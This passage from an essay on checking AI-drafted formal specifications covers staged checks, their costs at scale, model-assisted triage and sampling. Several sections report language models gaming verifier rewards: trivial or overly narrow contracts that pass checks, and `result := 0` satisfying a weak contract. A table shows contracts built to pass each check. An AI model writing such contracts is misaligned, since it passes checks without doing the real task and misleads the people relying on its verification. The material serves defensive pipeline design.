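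They also reply that an AI system can't be very dangerous unless it can predict the results of complicated plans, and that if it can, an accurate world model must be possible. Even if that is true, the people who write the specification may not have that model when they need it.

At level 5, people audit each part of a specification, but Vatsa, Shome and colleagues warn that access rules that look reasonable individually can together permit what no author intended. Tools that analyze the whole policy may help. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents one that computes which requests a policy allows and describes them in readable form. In the paper's user study, it raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes. The description still uses the policy's own terms, so it would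 show that approved transfers go through but not who approved them.

Dalrymple and colleagues' main reply is that other approaches to AI safety also need a specification, or at least a formal statement of what a system should optimise, and that regulators and the public could inspect their specification. This is a good argument for writing the rules down, but not for trusting a rule more because it comes with a proof.

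Supporters can also choose rules that are stricter than necessary. If a manager has to sign every payment with a key that the agent can't use, the agent gains nothing by splitting transfers and can't approve its own. But the manager then has to look at every invoice, which is much of the work the company wanted the agent to do.

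## Running the checks on thousands of AI-drafted specifications

An expert can spend a day on one payment rule, but not on each of 10,000 contracts that a language model drafts for a large codebase. At that volume, an error rate of a few percent leaves hundreds of faulty specifications. If the same check runs on every draft, the drafting model can also learn to pass it without writing better specifications.

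### Cheap checks first

A pipeline can run the checks from fastest to slowest, so that fewer drafts reach the slow ones. The table scales published times up to 10,000 specifications. The times come from different languages and machines, so only their orders of magnitude are worth comparing.

| Check | Published time | For 10,000 specifications | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static check of the text | under 10 milliseconds | under 2 minutes | a named predicate with little content |
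| Trying to prove `false` | 0.5 seconds per test | 1.4 hours, at one test each | any weak postcondition |
| Vacuity | one extra run per replaced part | no typical figure | weak clauses that have some effect |
| Output tests, run as code | 1 second | 2.7 hours | faults on untested inputs |
| Output tests, by proof | 7.7 seconds | 21 hours | faults on untested inputs |
| Program mutation | 22 minutes per file | 3,700 machine-hours | faults that no mutant imitates |
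| Independent drafts | up to 30 model responses | 300,000 responses | omissions that the drafts share |
| Reading the surviving mutants | 20 minutes per file | 3,300 hours of a person's time | whatever the reader overlooks |

The first running time is for Vempaty and colleagues' binding check, and the second is for the smoke tests on the JavaCard virtual machine. Vacuity checking has no typical time because the time needed to check the replacement formulas varies so much. On Intel's processor properties, they took from 1.1 to 26 times as long as the original check, and one set never finished.

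Huang and colleagues timed output tests on ten Dafny programs. Running the contract as ordinary code took about a second per program, while having Dafny prove each case took 7.7 seconds on average and 13.5 seconds on the longer competition programs. The faster method works only if the contract compiles into a runnable test, which failed for 17% of their training programs, mostly because of unresolved names. If the same share of 10,000 contracts needed the slower method, checking all 10,000 would take about six hours.

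Besides saving compute, trying to prove `false` first keeps the drafter from repairing the wrong clause. A contract with a contradictory precondition accepts every output, so output tests would make its postcondition look weak.

Before running every mutation operator, a pipeline can search for an input with two different outputs that the contract allows, as DafnyCert does. DafnyCert's search took about 53 seconds per method, so 10,000 methods would take about 150 hours. It found such an input for 78% of its methods. If the same share held, a person or a model would have to judge 7,800 examples. At half a minute each, which is only a guess, one person would need 65 hours.

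Comparing independent drafts comes late in the sequence of checks because it settles few cases. The two-language method accepted a draft for 30% of the tasks in one set and 9% in the other. At those rates, between 7,000 and 9,100 of 10,000 requests would end without an accepted draft.

### What the published rates would leave

Amaral and colleagues spent eight hours reading the surviving mutants of 24 files, or 20 minutes a file. At that rate, 10,000 files would take about 3,300 hours, roughly two years of work for one person. They found five weak specifications, or one for about every 1.6 hours of reading.

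Production code would probably take longer. The 24 files averaged 50 lines and 3.3 functions, and the collection that most of the study's programs came from includes exercises by people learning Dafny. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 C files from open-source projects, averaging 456 lines each, to test a system that drafts specifications. If such files produced as many survivors per line, and each survivor took as long to read, one file would take three hours and 10,000 files would take about 30,000 hours.

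LeetProof's error rate also comes from easy material. After all its checks, five of its 188 contracts were still faulty, which Feng and colleagues give as 2.6%. At that rate, about 260 of 10,000 specifications would be faulty. All five were too strict, but some weak specifications could still appear in a larger batch. When a sample of n contains no faults of a given kind, the true rate of that fault is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that is 1.6%, so up to about 160 of the 10,000 could be too weak.

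Each LeetProof task was a short, self-contained problem with a written description. Contracts in a large codebase depend on one another, and the requests behind them are rarely as complete as those descriptions, so the rate there is probably higher.

### Letting a model sort the alarms

More than half of the survivors in the MutDafny sample behaved exactly like the original program, so a tool that recognised equivalent mutants would save most of the reading. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on this task in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, using 3,302 pairs of program and mutant in Java and 1,088 in C. On average, the models had higher F1 scores than all ten older methods, beating conventional machine learning by 19% in Java and 7% in C. Small models trained further on labelled pairs did best, ahead of models given only a prompt.

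The best model needed 0.04 seconds per Java pair. At that speed, it would sort the 11,035 surviving mutants that MutDafny found in methods with postconditions in about eight minutes, while a person would need more than 300 hours. But the pairs came from only 37 programs, none of them in Dafny, so the model's accuracy on mutants that survive a verifier is unknown.

Calling a useful mutant equivalent is the more serious mistake because a weak specification may then go unnoticed, whereas calling an equivalent mutant useful wastes only about two minutes of someone's time. Only two mutants exposed the weak shared-elements contract. If the model wrongly dismissed one useful mutant in five, and its mistakes were independent, it would dismiss both 4% of the time. Using the model's verdicts to decide which mutants to read first is safer than using them to delete any.

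A model's mistakes matter less when a program can check its answer. The agent that settled DafnyCert's hard cases cost about 27 cents per method, and Dafny verified every result. DafnyCert left about 9% of its methods unsettled. At that rate, 10,000 methods would leave about 870 for the agent, which would cost roughly $230 to run on them.

AI judges have no such safeguard, and they would raise many false alarms across thousands of specifications. The blind-description method rejected about 8% of faithful Dafny contracts. At that rate, reviewers would needlessly read 800 of every 10,000 faithful contracts. Mei and Douglas's combination of checks flagged 45% of correct statements, which would lead to 4,500 needless readings per 10,000. That rate may be acceptable for a few critical specifications, but not for a whole codebase.

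### Training a model on the check

SpecRL (Huang et al.) uses output tests to train the drafter. For each Dafny method that already has a verified contract, a language model proposes inputs, and running the method on them gives the right outputs. A model then suggests wrong outputs that a weak contract might accept. For a program that returns the maximum of a list, the tests on [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] include the wrong outputs 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. The program returns −1 for an empty list, so another test pairs the empty list with the wrong output 99. Building 58,256 such tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250.

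During training, the drafter receives the method without its contract and writes eight candidate versions. Each version earns

reward = 0.05 (readable Dafny) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × share of wrong outputs rejected

and a version that fails at one stage earns nothing for the later ones. Training then makes the versions that scored above the group's average more likely. The upper-bound contract, restricted to non-empty lists, rejects only one of the four wrong outputs above and earns 0.625. A contract that also requires the result to be in a non-empty list rejects three and earns 0.875.

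Under this reward, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 because it verifies, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify earns 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to trivial contracts and to versions that change the program or add an `assume` statement.

The evaluation used 232 competition programs that were not in the training data. The table shows results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, given one attempt per program. The comparison model was trained with a yes-or-no reward for whether its contract was provably at least as strong as the dataset's reference contract.

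| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reference reward | SpecRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 18.2% | 17.6% | 24.3% |
| Drafts that verify | 5.4% | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| Drafts provably at least as strong as the reference | 2.9% | 3.0% | 5.9% |

The first row uses the kind of test that SpecRL trains on, but on new programs. The last row is better evidence, because Dafny proves the comparison with the reference and SpecRL never trained on that comparison. SpecRL doubled the pass rate there and beat the model that had trained on it. The gains therefore extend beyond the training measure, but 94% of SpecRL's single attempts still failed the comparison.

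One method in the study shows how the reference reward can stop encouraging stronger contracts. The method should report whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract requires only that if the result is true, such an item exists, so it accepts a method that always returns false. The comparison model added a clause that requires true when the first item matches. Its contract was then stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, so training gave no further incentive to cover the other positions. That contract rejected five of eight wrong outputs, while SpecRL's "if and only if" contract rejected all eight.

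Huang and colleagues also trained a smaller model without the reward for verifying. The share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22% to 29%, but the share of drafts that verified fell below its level before training. One would expect this from a score that counts only wrong outputs, since `ensures false` rejects every output, right or wrong.

### Passing a check without a stronger contract

*Re:Form* (2025) introduced the reference reward for a similar reason. Researchers first rewarded a model for writing Dafny specifications that verify, and the model learned to write weak ones that pass trivially.

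A model that writes programs can exploit weak specifications too. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for fixed contracts, with a reward from the verifier. The average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58. Tan read the model's answers to five of those tasks. One contract, for a problem about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, and the model satisfied it with `result := 0`.

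In another task, the contract referred to a helper function that computes the answer, and the model called it. Tan counts this as exploitation too, but that contract allows only the right answer, so the flaw is in the exercise rather than the specification.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 score a wider set of tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334. On these tasks the reward peaked at 0.25 and ended at 0.10. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the drop from the original reward doesn't measure how much of it came from weak contracts.

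*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the damage more directly, by training a model against deliberately faulty checkers while scoring every answer with an exact checker. With one lenient checker, the model's true reward ended below that of a model trained on the exact checker in every repeated run, and the gap was statistically significant in most runs. A second lenient checker, built differently, did more harm.

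The same thing could happen to each check on a contract. These examples are for the maximum program on lists of non-negative numbers:

| Check | A contract that passes it | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding check | `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)`, defined as "result < 0 or result ≥ 0" | proving the predicate from no assumptions |
| Test for postconditions that are always true | `ensures result != -7` | almost any wrong output |
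| A fixed set of wrong outputs for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | `ensures nums == [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] ==> result == 5` | a wrong output for any other list |

A correct program satisfies all three contracts. The last one would score 100% on its tests but allow any result for a list that isn't in them.

A drafter can produce such contracts without training, because many pipelines send a rejected draft back for another attempt. Suppose a check catches 90% of weak drafts, and on some tasks the model never writes a correct one. With one attempt, 10% of those tasks end with a weak contract that passed. With ten independent attempts, the share is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Retries help on tasks the model can do, but on the others they make the pipeline more likely to accept a weak contract. A pipeline should therefore limit the attempts and record how many each accepted draft needed.

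### Keeping the drafter away from the tests

Feedback improves drafts, so it helps to show the drafter some of the results. Ma and colleagues' system gives the drafter the altered programs that its specification failed to rule out, and repeats this until the verifier rejects a set share of the altered programs or the rounds run out. With these specifications, the verifier proved 1,022 of 1,421 target properties of open-source C programs, compared with 883 for OpenAI's Codex. But the drafter also saw those properties while planning, so the result shows only that it can support goals it knows about.

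A pipeline can give such feedback on one set of wrong outputs and keep a second set hidden. If a contract scores 100% on the visible set and 20% on the hidden one, the drafter has fitted the contract to the visible set. The hidden set needs different inputs as well as different outputs, because otherwise the clause about [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] would pass both.

Fresh mutants serve the same purpose, and the results of *POSTCONDBENCH* suggest they do so better if they come from another source. The hidden tests lose their value once someone tunes the drafter's prompt on their results, so they need regular replacement.

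The model that wrote a contract should not also write its tests, because both may contain the same mistake, as happened with three of LeetProof's contracts. Using a different model reduces this risk, but the two models may still share some errors.

The checks themselves also need testing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes searching a checker for loopholes before training a model on it. It gives the example of a checker that accepts whatever a program prints as evidence that the program is correct. An engineer could test a specification pipeline by submitting `ensures true` and the three contracts in the table, then confirming that the pipeline rejects them all.

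### One omission in thousands of contracts

If 260 faulty specifications each have a different fault, other safeguards may catch many of them. Suppose two components must both enforce a daily payment limit, and each contract has a 2.6% chance of omitting it. If the omissions are independent, both contracts lack the limit in about 7 of 10,000 such pairs. If both contracts come from a model that misreads the same kind of request in the same way, both lack it in 260 pairs. Comparing the drafts would not reveal the omission, because both have it, and anyone who finds the gap in one system can try to exploit it in all the others.

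A common omission is easy to find by reading a few contracts. In the pipeline that Vempaty and colleagues reran, 94.7% of the verified HumanEval attempts had no postcondition, so almost any sample of two or three would have shown the problem. To find rarer faults, experts need to compare a larger random sample with the original requests.

Suppose experts review 300 accepted specifications, chosen at random from 10,000. At 20 minutes each, this takes 100 hours.

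- If they find no faults, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, so up to 100 faulty specifications may remain.
- If they find eight, the estimate is 2.7%, with a 95% range of about 1.2% to 5.2%, or 120 to 520 specifications.

Narrowing that range takes much more work. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, the sample needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

specifications. For p = 2.6% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 970, which takes 320 hours. That is still a tenth of the time needed to read everything.

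These figures hold only if the experts notice every fault, and Siu and colleagues' experiment suggests that people often approve specifications that are too weak. To measure how many faults the experts miss, one can plant known faults in the sample. If the experts catch 30 of 40 planted faults, they probably miss about a quarter of the real ones too, and the estimate of 2.7% rises to 3.6%. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so even 3.6% may be too low.

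A random sample can also miss a fault that is confined to a small group. If only 20 of the 10,000 specifications concern payments and all 20 lack the daily limit, a random sample of 300 has a 54% chance of containing none of them. It makes sense to read every specification whose failure would be serious and to sample the rest.

An estimate applies only to the drafter and prompt that produced the batch. The missing postconditions in Vempaty and colleagues' study came from a single example in the prompt, so even a small prompt edit justifies drawing a new sample.
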